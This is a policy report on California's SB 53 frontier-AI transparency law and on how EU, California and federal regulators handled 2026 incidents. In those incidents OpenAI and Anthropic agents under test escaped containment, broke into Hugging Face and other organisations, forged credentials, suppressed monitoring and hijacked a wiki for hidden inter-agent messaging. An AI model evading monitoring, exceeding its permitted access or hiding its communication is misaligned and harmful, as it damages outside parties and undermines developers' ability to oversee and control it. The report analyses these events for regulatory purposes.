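| Document | Who produces it | Where it goes | When | What the state must do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Company website | Company reviews it yearly and publishes material changes within 30 days | Nothing specific |
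| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Company website | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Nothing specific |
| Internal-use risk summary | Large frontier developers | Cal OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Restrict access to staff who need to know |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Cal OES | Within 15 days of discovery | Review it, and cover it in an anonymised annual summary |

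The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased weights. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

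The law doesn't say how low the risk has to be. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), it sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. An official reading a framework could therefore check that it covers all ten subjects, but would have no state standard to compare the answers with.

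A large developer must follow its own framework, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty once the company publishes it. That gives the company a reason to promise little, or to write too vaguely for anyone to prove a breach. The company can also change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders could spend up to a month judging a release against a version the company has already replaced.

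The basic transparency report gives only the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps they took under the framework. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. Even this fuller report can contain much less than an EU Model Report.

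Companies may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, but SB 53 doesn't give Cal OES a right to see it.

### The summaries nobody has to read

The internal-use risk summaries should be the most informative of the four for an official. A developer has to produce a transparency report only when it makes a model available for others to use. Until then, the confidential summary may be the only regular account of the model's risks that the state receives.

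Yet the duty to review doesn't cover these summaries, so officials may read them but don't have to. SB 53 requires Cal OES only to set up a way for companies to submit them and to protect them from unauthorised access.

The law also specifies very little about their contents. A company sends "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law doesn't list required topics or set a minimum length. The company's framework must describe how it assesses such risks, so a reader could compare the two documents. If the company promised in its framework to test whether the model could evade monitoring, and the summary didn't mention such a test, the reader could start by asking why.

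An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their internal-use assessments. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, later amendments replaced this with confidential summaries. The secrecy is reasonable because an honest assessment might describe weaknesses in a company's monitoring that an attacker could use. But the amendments dropped public disclosure without requiring an official to read the summaries.

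It's also unclear how easily Cal OES could get expert help with the internal-use summaries. The law expressly lets Cal OES and the Attorney General send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. That permission doesn't cover the summaries, which only people with a specific need to know may see. Cal OES could perhaps argue that a federal model tester has such a need, but the law doesn't settle the point.

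### What counts as a critical safety incident

Cal OES has to review an incident report only if a developer files one, so a great deal depends on the definition. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
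- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The first three categories require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a leading model and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft to Cal OES. The EU's Code of Practice would call for a report of the same theft within five days. The California bill was broader until amendments limited some of the categories to incidents that result in harm, according to the committee's analysis. The whistleblower part of SB 53 still has a wider definition, which also covers weight theft that leads to property loss.

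The fourth kind is the only one that covers a warning sign, and it relies heavily on the company's judgement. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model has done enough further training to pass California's threshold. On 1 March 2027 its engineers discover that a copy of the model used inside the company has been hiding its actions from the monitoring system. If this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, the company must report it by 16 March. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use. The company doesn't have to send logs, explain the cause or say what it has done about the problem. It may file an amended report if it learns more.

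If the company instead decides that the risk hasn't materially increased, it files no report, so Cal OES has nothing to review. The Attorney General could later argue that the company should have reported, but would first have to find out what had happened.

In a case similar to this example, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Whether this met the fourth definition depends on whether the agents used deception and how much they raised the risk. No public record shows whether OpenAI filed an incident report about it.

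If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which could be the police instead of Cal OES. This makes sense in an emergency, but the first official to hear about a dangerous model may know nothing about AI.

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents too. A business whose systems a model had attacked could send its own account, which might contradict the developer's. Cal OES "may" review reports from the public but doesn't have to.

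### The Cal OES portal

Reports arrive through a secure online portal under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of Cal OES. Cal OES's public page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to the portal, names the two kinds of confidential report and repeats parts of the law. As of August 2026, the page offered no guidance on when deception by a model becomes reportable or how detailed an internal-use summary should be. It also didn't describe what happens after a company files, such as whether an official acknowledges the report, checks that it is complete or sends questions.

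The center usually works on cybersecurity. Its legal duties, which the database Counsel Stack reproduces, include warning government agencies and others about cyberattacks, sharing threat information and assessing risks to critical infrastructure. The center is a sensible recipient for a report about a hacking model, but a less obvious one for a summary about biological weapons.

The Cal OES portal page doesn't give a count of filings, and neither do the governor's announcements, the Attorney General's announcements or press coverage up to early December 2026. Cal OES could have received no incident reports, because most of the definition requires someone to have been hurt. It probably has at least a few summaries, because a large developer that assessed its internal use and kept to the three-month schedule would have sent three or four by early December.

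Those sources also contain no example of Cal OES questioning a developer about a filing, finding a report inadequate or asking for a correction. In the office's one known statement about a particular case, deputy director Jonathan Snow told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Somebody at Cal OES had evidently compared the facts with the definition. But the details had become public through OpenAI and outside investigators, so the statement does not show how the office handles a filing.

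Cal OES has limited means of checking the reports it receives. SB 53 doesn't authorise the office to demand documents, inspect a company or test a model. Officials can ask a developer for more information, and many companies would probably answer, but the law doesn't oblige them to. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to manage their risks while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. That description overstates Cal OES's powers. The Attorney General can investigate with subpoenas, but usually does so when a breach is already suspected.

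The same report, published more than ten months after the law took effect, treats some basic matters as choices the state still has to make, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. Cal OES may have settled some of these matters internally, but nothing it has published shows that.

SB 53 lets Cal OES adopt one kind of regulation, which could reduce the number of reports it gets. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer could then comply by following the federal rules, even if those didn't require it to report to California. California would presumably rely on federal officials to receive and read the reports instead.

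### The first annual summaries

The first public account of the incident reports is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a register of reports that agencies owe the legislature. Starting then, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor anonymised, combined information each year about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. As of August, Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* listed nothing on SB 53 for 2026.

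The summary will cover only reviewed incidents, so a simple count would show how many reports Cal OES has examined. It may not show much more, because if only two companies have reported incidents, almost any detail could reveal which company did what. Cal OES must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It could still safely describe its own work, such as how many reports led to written questions and how long an official usually took to read one. The law neither requires nor forbids this.

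The internal-use summaries aren't part of this annual report. Cal OES could receive dozens of them without publishing a word about what they contain.

Two other state bodies have reports due at about the same time. The Attorney General must summarise reports from whistleblowers, again without identifying anyone. The Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Outsiders mostly can't do this at present, because the threshold depends on training compute.

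### Enforcement by the Attorney General

Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties, which reach $1 million per violation depending on how serious it is. A large developer can face a penalty for four things:

- failing to publish or send a required document that meets the law;
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk or its compliance with its framework;
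- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to follow its own framework.

The law sets no penalty for frontier developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less, although they also have to report incidents.

The maximum penalty was $10 million before the amendments, according to the committee's analysis. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and trivial for the biggest developers. It is also far below the EU's maximum fine. Fines for several violations would add up, and a company preparing to sell shares might fear the publicity more than the fine. But the fine alone seems too small to affect whether a company delays an important release.

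To prove that a company didn't follow its framework, the Attorney General's staff would have to do much of what a technical reviewer does. They would have to work out what the framework required for a particular model, obtain the company's records and show that the company had done something else. It would be fairly easy to prove that a company had skipped a promised test, but much harder to prove that it had run the test too badly to count.

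Employees could help with this, since an engineer might know that managers had skipped a test the company promised in its framework. SB 53 protects employees who tell the Attorney General about a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The amendments removed contractors from this protection. Other California whistleblower laws may still protect some of the people SB 53 leaves out.

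### The Midas Project's allegation

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. It alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this and told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

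OpenAI itself had rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach that category. The disagreement was about whether OpenAI had then done what the framework required for such a model.

This complaint is a useful test of the law because outsiders made it by comparing a release with a published promise, a check that publishing frameworks is supposed to make possible. An official could have followed up by asking OpenAI how it interpreted the framework internally and what evidence it based the release decision on. Searches up to early December 2026 found no lawsuit, official finding or announced inquiry on the allegation. The Attorney General may have looked into it privately and found no breach. A short public answer would still have helped the other large developers, who all have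 frameworks and would like to know how strictly the state interprets them.

### The case against OpenAI

In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office announced an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face, and on 30 September it served OpenAI with a subpoena. According to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, the subpoena was meant to compel more details about the security of the company's models and the risks they pose. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the department was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly, and Cheng (2026) reports in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither statement mentions a review of the reports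 that developers send to Cal OES.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, impose penalties and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations.

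The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, while it had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI may have described some of the others in its confidential summaries to Cal OES, but there is no public evidence either way. Still, this is the clearest documented case in California of officials asking a frontier developer about its safety and learning something its published reports had left out.

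OpenAI objected that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. The court had not ruled on the allegations by early December.

Neither the Associated Press nor the Xinhua account of the complaint lists SB 53 as a separate claim. SB 53's penalties per violation are much larger than the $2,500 the state is seeking from each defendant under the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court might count differently, and the requested orders may well matter more to Bonta than the money.

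Bonta probably relied on older laws partly because Cal OES had already said the attack wasn't reportable under SB 53, so a failure to report it would have been a poor basis for a case. He could in principle have used SB 53's ban on misleading statements, since he alleges in the lawsuit that OpenAI's safety promises are deceptive. But he would have had to connect those statements to a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, whereas the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices generally.

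### Is disclosure enough?

Some critics had predicted this difficulty. In January 2026, Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* argued that addressing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, and that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions." It compared the law with SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required audits and created a dedicated regulatory board. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

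Ziosi and colleagues make the best case for starting with disclosure. Because AI changes quickly, a government that acts early may lock in the wrong rules, but waiting may leave the public exposed. Developers' reports can give lawmakers the evidence to write better rules later. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on someone studying the reports.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, whereas California usually allows 15 days. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).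 California's legislature had considered requiring audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement from SB 53. An audit could provide the independent test that California's law lacks, provided that the auditor tests the company's claims as well as its paperwork.

California may still catch up. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Newsom has also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

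In November a state report recommended that California go much further by setting baseline safety standards, requiring independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, widening incident reporting, and taking the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Officials could then compare a developer's framework with state standards and check its claims against test results. These were still recommendations in early December, so Cal OES continued to work with the powers it received in 2025.

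## How did the authorities handle the 2026 incidents of AI agents breaking into outside systems?

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their closed test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to look for the answers. That summer, an Anthropic model that was also being tested gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

By mid-November the EU's AI Office, California's Attorney General and a US federal agency had all formally demanded information about safety incidents, on different legal grounds. Lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that a company is still testing. California's SB 53 does cover such models, but in most cases it requires a report only when somebody has been hurt.

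### What the companies knew, and when

Most of the early dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the breach, which the company published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders trace suspicious network activity to a hacking test and advise that the test can continue |
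| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator control of an internal system, and takes the system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unknown party's AI agent has attacked it |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its models were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
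| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public, having told the European Commission beforehand, according to Commission officials |
| 30 July | Anthropic tells the public about its three breaches, also after telling the Commission |
| 10 August | Cal OES tells state legislators that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold |
| 30 September | California's Attorney General serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
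| 9 October | The EU's Scientific Panel holds a special meeting on models escaping control |
| October | The AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the incidents |
| 14 October | The Federal Trade Commission demands documents from both companies |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |
| 4 December | The European Commission is still assessing the two companies' replies |

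Hugging Face detected the attack itself and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed something wrong three days after Hugging Face's announcement. A stricter reporting deadline would have made little difference, because OpenAI, which might have had to report the breach, didn't yet know what its models had done.

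OpenAI accepts that some of the earlier warnings could have prompted it to respond sooner. It also reports that, in early July, its incident response leaders did not realise how significant the agents' communication with each other was.

The EU's Code of Practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own system on 5 July counted as one, the deadline would have fallen on 10 July, the day before agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI could argue that the takeover was a contained problem in a test. But a regulator that received a report could at least have asked why the company restarted its tests after two days.

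The timing of Anthropic's case is less clear. In the Reuters report *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* of 31 July, Foo dates Anthropic's disclosure to the previous day but doesn't say when the company discovered the breaches.

### Did the EU learn of the breach from a blog post?

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. But on 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them "bilaterally" before the incidents became public, as Foo reports.

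The officials described private contacts with the Commission. They contradict Benifei if he meant the Commission, but both accounts could be true if he meant the EU's institutions more widely. The officials did not say when the contacts took place. OpenAI published its post only two days after it first detected suspicious activity, so the Commission probably had at most two days' notice, and possibly as little as an hour.

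In its 21 July post and the updates it added a week later, OpenAI (2026) described its contacts with a software supplier, outside advisers and Hugging Face. It didn't mention telling any regulator, which leaves open whether it did.

There is decent evidence that OpenAI told the Commission about the breach, but the available accounts don't establish whether it filed a formal incident report under the EU AI Act or just briefed officials. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable under the Act and that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. The officials' description fits a briefing at least as well as a formal filing, since they expected the companies to send more information and had not yet decided whether to follow up formally.

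In a separate case, the Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed a formal report. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to each other, making roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the takeover. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, although its leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

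Regnier, the Commission spokesman, then confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but refused to say when. Without that date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as the Act requires.

Regnier also said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take. The Next Web took this as a sign that the Commission was reading the substance of the report. It may have been, but Regnier was describing what the Commission expects of incident reports in general and didn't identify anything it had questioned in this one.

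### The AI Office's questions in the autumn

The AI Office sent its autumn requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

This is the clearest known case of the Office reading a developer's documents and finding them inadequate. The evidence comes from the press, and no published account describes what the documents contained or lacked. The Office may have found a serious gap, or it may have wanted the same information in a formal answer.

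The Scientific Panel contributed to the questions. On 9 October it held a special meeting with Virkkunen. According to the European Commission, the meeting covered loss of control of models, how well people can monitor them, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the experts warned that leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate cybersecurity and safety practices. They were also concerned that many incidents might go unreported and that more capable models tend to drift further from their intended objectives.

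After the meeting, the Panel contributed questions to the requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists what the Office asked both companies:

- every instance in which a model had breached containment;
- whether the breaches affected the EU;
- what the company had since changed in its risk assessment and its safety and security practices.

The first question addresses the experts' concern about unreported incidents, because a company can't answer it by describing only the cases that made the news. The Office can also compare OpenAI's answer with the more than 80 incidents alleged in California's lawsuit. If OpenAI gave a much lower figure, the Office would have good reason to ask how the company counted.

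The answers about effects in the EU may determine whether the Commission has jurisdiction, since its case for applying the Act depends partly on those effects. The Office could compare the answers to the third question with each company's Safety and Security Framework to find promised changes that the company never added. No public record shows that it has made either comparison.

According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A company that can no longer follow what its models are doing will probably undercount containment breaches, even if it answers the Commission honestly.

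#### Two rounds that are easy to confuse

Press reports sometimes confuse these requests with the broader ones that the Office sent to model providers in August (on the 24th, according to Mätzler). Virkkunen's speeches help explain the confusion. In Dublin on 14 October, she said that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Those were subjects of the August requests, and Constantin points out that she named no companies in the speech.

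Five days earlier, in opening remarks to the Panel, Virkkunen had described the first requests as going to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Euronews then reported the Dublin remarks together with the news about OpenAI and Anthropic, so readers could easily mistake the subjects of the August requests for the autumn questions. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, instead treats the August requests as a response to the summer's break-ins. Those break-ins may well have influenced the August questions, but the demand for a full count of containment breaches appears only in descriptions of the autumn requests.

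The Office may have written to the two companies more than once in the autumn. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), from the German news agency dpa-AFX, reported on 9 October that the Commission had already demanded information from both companies after several cyberattacks. The Panel contributed its questions after meeting that day. In November, the news site Rapporteur described a request for additional information, according to Uuk. The Commission's account of the Panel's work gives no dates for the requests.

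#### What the replies might lead to

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had announced no formal proceedings by early December, although headlines had described it as "investigating" the companies since October.

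There is also no public sign that the AI Office has examined the models involved. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the break-in, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. Because OpenAI arranged these checks, they can't replace an examination in which the regulator decides what to test. They may still be valuable, particularly as METR and Redwood were to publish their own findings.

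### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

The Commission can fine OpenAI or Anthropic over these incidents only if the Act applies to them. MLex (2026) explains that the Act exempts research, testing and development of AI models that a company has not placed on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in the real world.

The best argument against the Commission is that the Act did not yet cover the model that did most of the hacking, an internal research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. According to Huxiu, the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The duties to assess risks and report serious incidents fall on providers, who by definition put a model on the market. On this reading, the prototype's escape did not bring it under the Act.

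Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service. Küsters also concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because they exempt testing before a model reaches the market.

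The clearest account of the Commission's position comes from an anonymous official, who told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

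The comparison is somewhat persuasive, since a research exemption makes little sense once the research damages someone else's property. The rule on real-world testing might also support the comparison, but that rule seems written for planned trials. MLex found it unclear how the rule would apply to a model that escapes by accident.

The Commission has a stronger argument in OpenAI's case because a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part. DIGITAL SME, which represents smaller technology companies, argues that this model was a released product available in Europe, so OpenAI already had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. The technical report confirms that agents running on one model or the other executed code on Hugging Face's servers.

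OpenAI had disabled some of Sol's safeguards for the test. But the Commission treats a company's later versions of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, so disabling safeguards would be unlikely to make Sol count as an unreleased model. OpenAI could still argue that the prototype drove the attack and that Sol's part was minor. That argument might help in a dispute over blame, but it is a weaker defence against a duty to report, because the Code requires a company to report once it reasonably suspects that its model contributed to serious harm.

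Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the Commission could also address the incidents less directly, by treating them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would then ask whether the company had properly considered the danger of its own tests, and would not need to establish when an agent crossed from testing into the market. Lawyers would probably still invoke the research exemption.

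The outcome may be different for Anthropic. The Commission will have a weaker case if Anthropic had not yet released the model, which Euronews described only as recent, or if none of the three organisations had a connection with the EU.

OpenAI's use of Sol probably gives the Commission enough to justify its questions, but the next escape may involve only an unreleased model. Herbosch warns that future incidents may not be reportable, even though this one was. Companies test their most capable models before release, so this reporting gap covers the period when regulators most need to hear about an escape.

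Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission in September to explain its interpretation as soon as possible. On 9 October Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Her statement is not precise enough for a company deciding whether it must report an escape within five days.

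### Did California's law require a report?

SB 53 avoids the EU's problem because it also covers models that a company uses only internally. But three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm of a kind nobody has reported in these incidents.

| What SB 53 covers | Did the Hugging Face breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury | No known theft of OpenAI's weights, and no known injury |
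| A catastrophic risk that materialises | No known harm near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but there is no known injury |
| Deception of the developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

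There is a reasonable case that OpenAI should have reported an incident of the fourth kind. Before the Hugging Face breach, one agent used a forged credential to gain administrator rights in a system on OpenAI's network. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not whether a model would deceive its developer. Agents that can then break into another company without human direction also seem to pose a greater risk of the serious cyberattacks that SB 53 addresses.

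However, fooling software is not obviously the same as deceiving the company that runs it, and a court could rule either way. The agents got through technical barriers while looking for test answers, and OpenAI's report doesn't establish that they set out to mislead its staff.

Cal OES told legislators on 10 August that the attack fell below the threshold. OpenAI had not yet published its technical report, which described the forged credential and the earlier warnings. Cal OES may have had those details privately. If it didn't, it reached its conclusion without the facts most relevant to the fourth category, and there is no public sign that it reconsidered the question.

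Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI sent Cal OES a report anyway, because such reports are confidential. The office's statement to legislators shows only that it thought no report was required. It has made no known public ruling on Anthropic's three breaches. Unauthorised access alone would not make them reportable, and without details of how the model got in, outsiders can't tell whether the deception category applies.

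California learned more from the Attorney General's investigation, and it could sue under older laws without showing that SB 53 required OpenAI to report any of the incidents.

### What the federal government did

After the 2024 reporting scheme ended, OpenAI and Anthropic had no general duty to report these incidents to a federal AI regulator. The known federal response came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law.

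News organisations reported on 30 September that the FTC had confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are compulsory orders similar to subpoenas, for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny. Axios's source was a person familiar with the investigation.

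The FTC could obtain internal records that neither company would put in a public report. But in a consumer-protection case it normally examines whether a company misled or harmed its customers, and those most directly affected here were the outside organisations whose systems the agents entered. The FTC might determine whether a company's risk assessments were accurate, but only if that mattered to the consumer case.

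CAISI could in principle study how the agents escaped, but none of its known published evaluations covers these incidents. The federal AI task force is planning an early-warning system for breaches, which would be better suited to events like those of early July. At that point, OpenAI had already found agents in control of an internal system, but Hugging Face had not yet lost control of any of its systems. A warning would have helped only if OpenAI had recognised the danger and sent it within six days.

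## Who reads the reports, and can they test the claims?

The AI Office has the largest known team for examining developers' reports. It probably has enough people to read every Model Report it receives, but testing the main claims in each would occupy at least half of its safety unit. CAISI has more testing experience, but it has little money and no permanent head. The number of people California has assigned to SB 53 is not known.

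| | EU AI Office | BIS (2024 survey) | CAISI | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff on frontier models | 38 in the safety unit, 34 in the compliance unit (July 2026) | No known figure | No known figure. Its money would pay for roughly 30 technical staff | No known figure |
| Technical background | Most of the safety unit, particularly in cybersecurity | No known figure. BIS was asking for money to hire specialists | Staff design and run model tests | Reports go to a cybersecurity centre |
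| Budget | €46.5 million for the whole Office (2025 estimate) | $191 million for the whole bureau | About $15 million (fiscal year 2026) | $3 billion for all of Cal OES |
| Access to models | Legal power since August 2026, no known use | None under the draft rule | By agreement, often with reduced safeguards | No power under SB 53 |
| Outside experts | Scientific Panel of 60, and a power to appoint evaluators | None known | Other agencies, the UK's AI Security Institute, private partners | None known |

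The budgets aren't comparable, because most of the money at Cal OES goes to grants and disaster funding, and BIS's budget also paid for export controls. Only CAISI's figure is close to a budget for work on advanced AI.

### How many people work on this in Brussels?

Published staff counts for the AI Office range from about 35 to 145, mainly because some cover the whole Office and others a single unit. In June 2026 Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe reported the reply). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Two days later, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported a Commission official's more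 detailed count of 145 people in six teams, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance.

The 36 and the "over 40" almost certainly describe the same unit. A few departures, or temporary staff whom only one person counted, would explain the difference. The official's 38 is the best figure because it came with a count for the neighbouring team. It also fits the combined total of 71 for the two units in Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Uuk cites a similar New York Times count of about 40 in September. The Office's web page, the European Commission's *European AI Office*, is probably out of date, because it gives the same figure of more than 125 staff that Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025.

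The total of 145 is a poor measure of how many people could review a developer's report, because the other four units work on subjects such as robotics, health and innovation. Even the compliance unit has many duties besides supervising model providers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. Nobody has published how many people read Model Reports.

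The Commission has proposed 38 more posts; the safety unit also has 38 now. Fortune (2026) described the expansion as already happening, but the Commission official told Soares that it depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis reports that the Commission had advertised contract positions and expected about 40 to become available during 2027. The existing staff therefore had to handle the first formal requests and most of the replies.

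### Slow hiring

The Office also spent much of its first two years without senior technical leadership. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the safety unit had no head until December 2025, when the job went to Delescluse, who had worked on digital policy for two decades.

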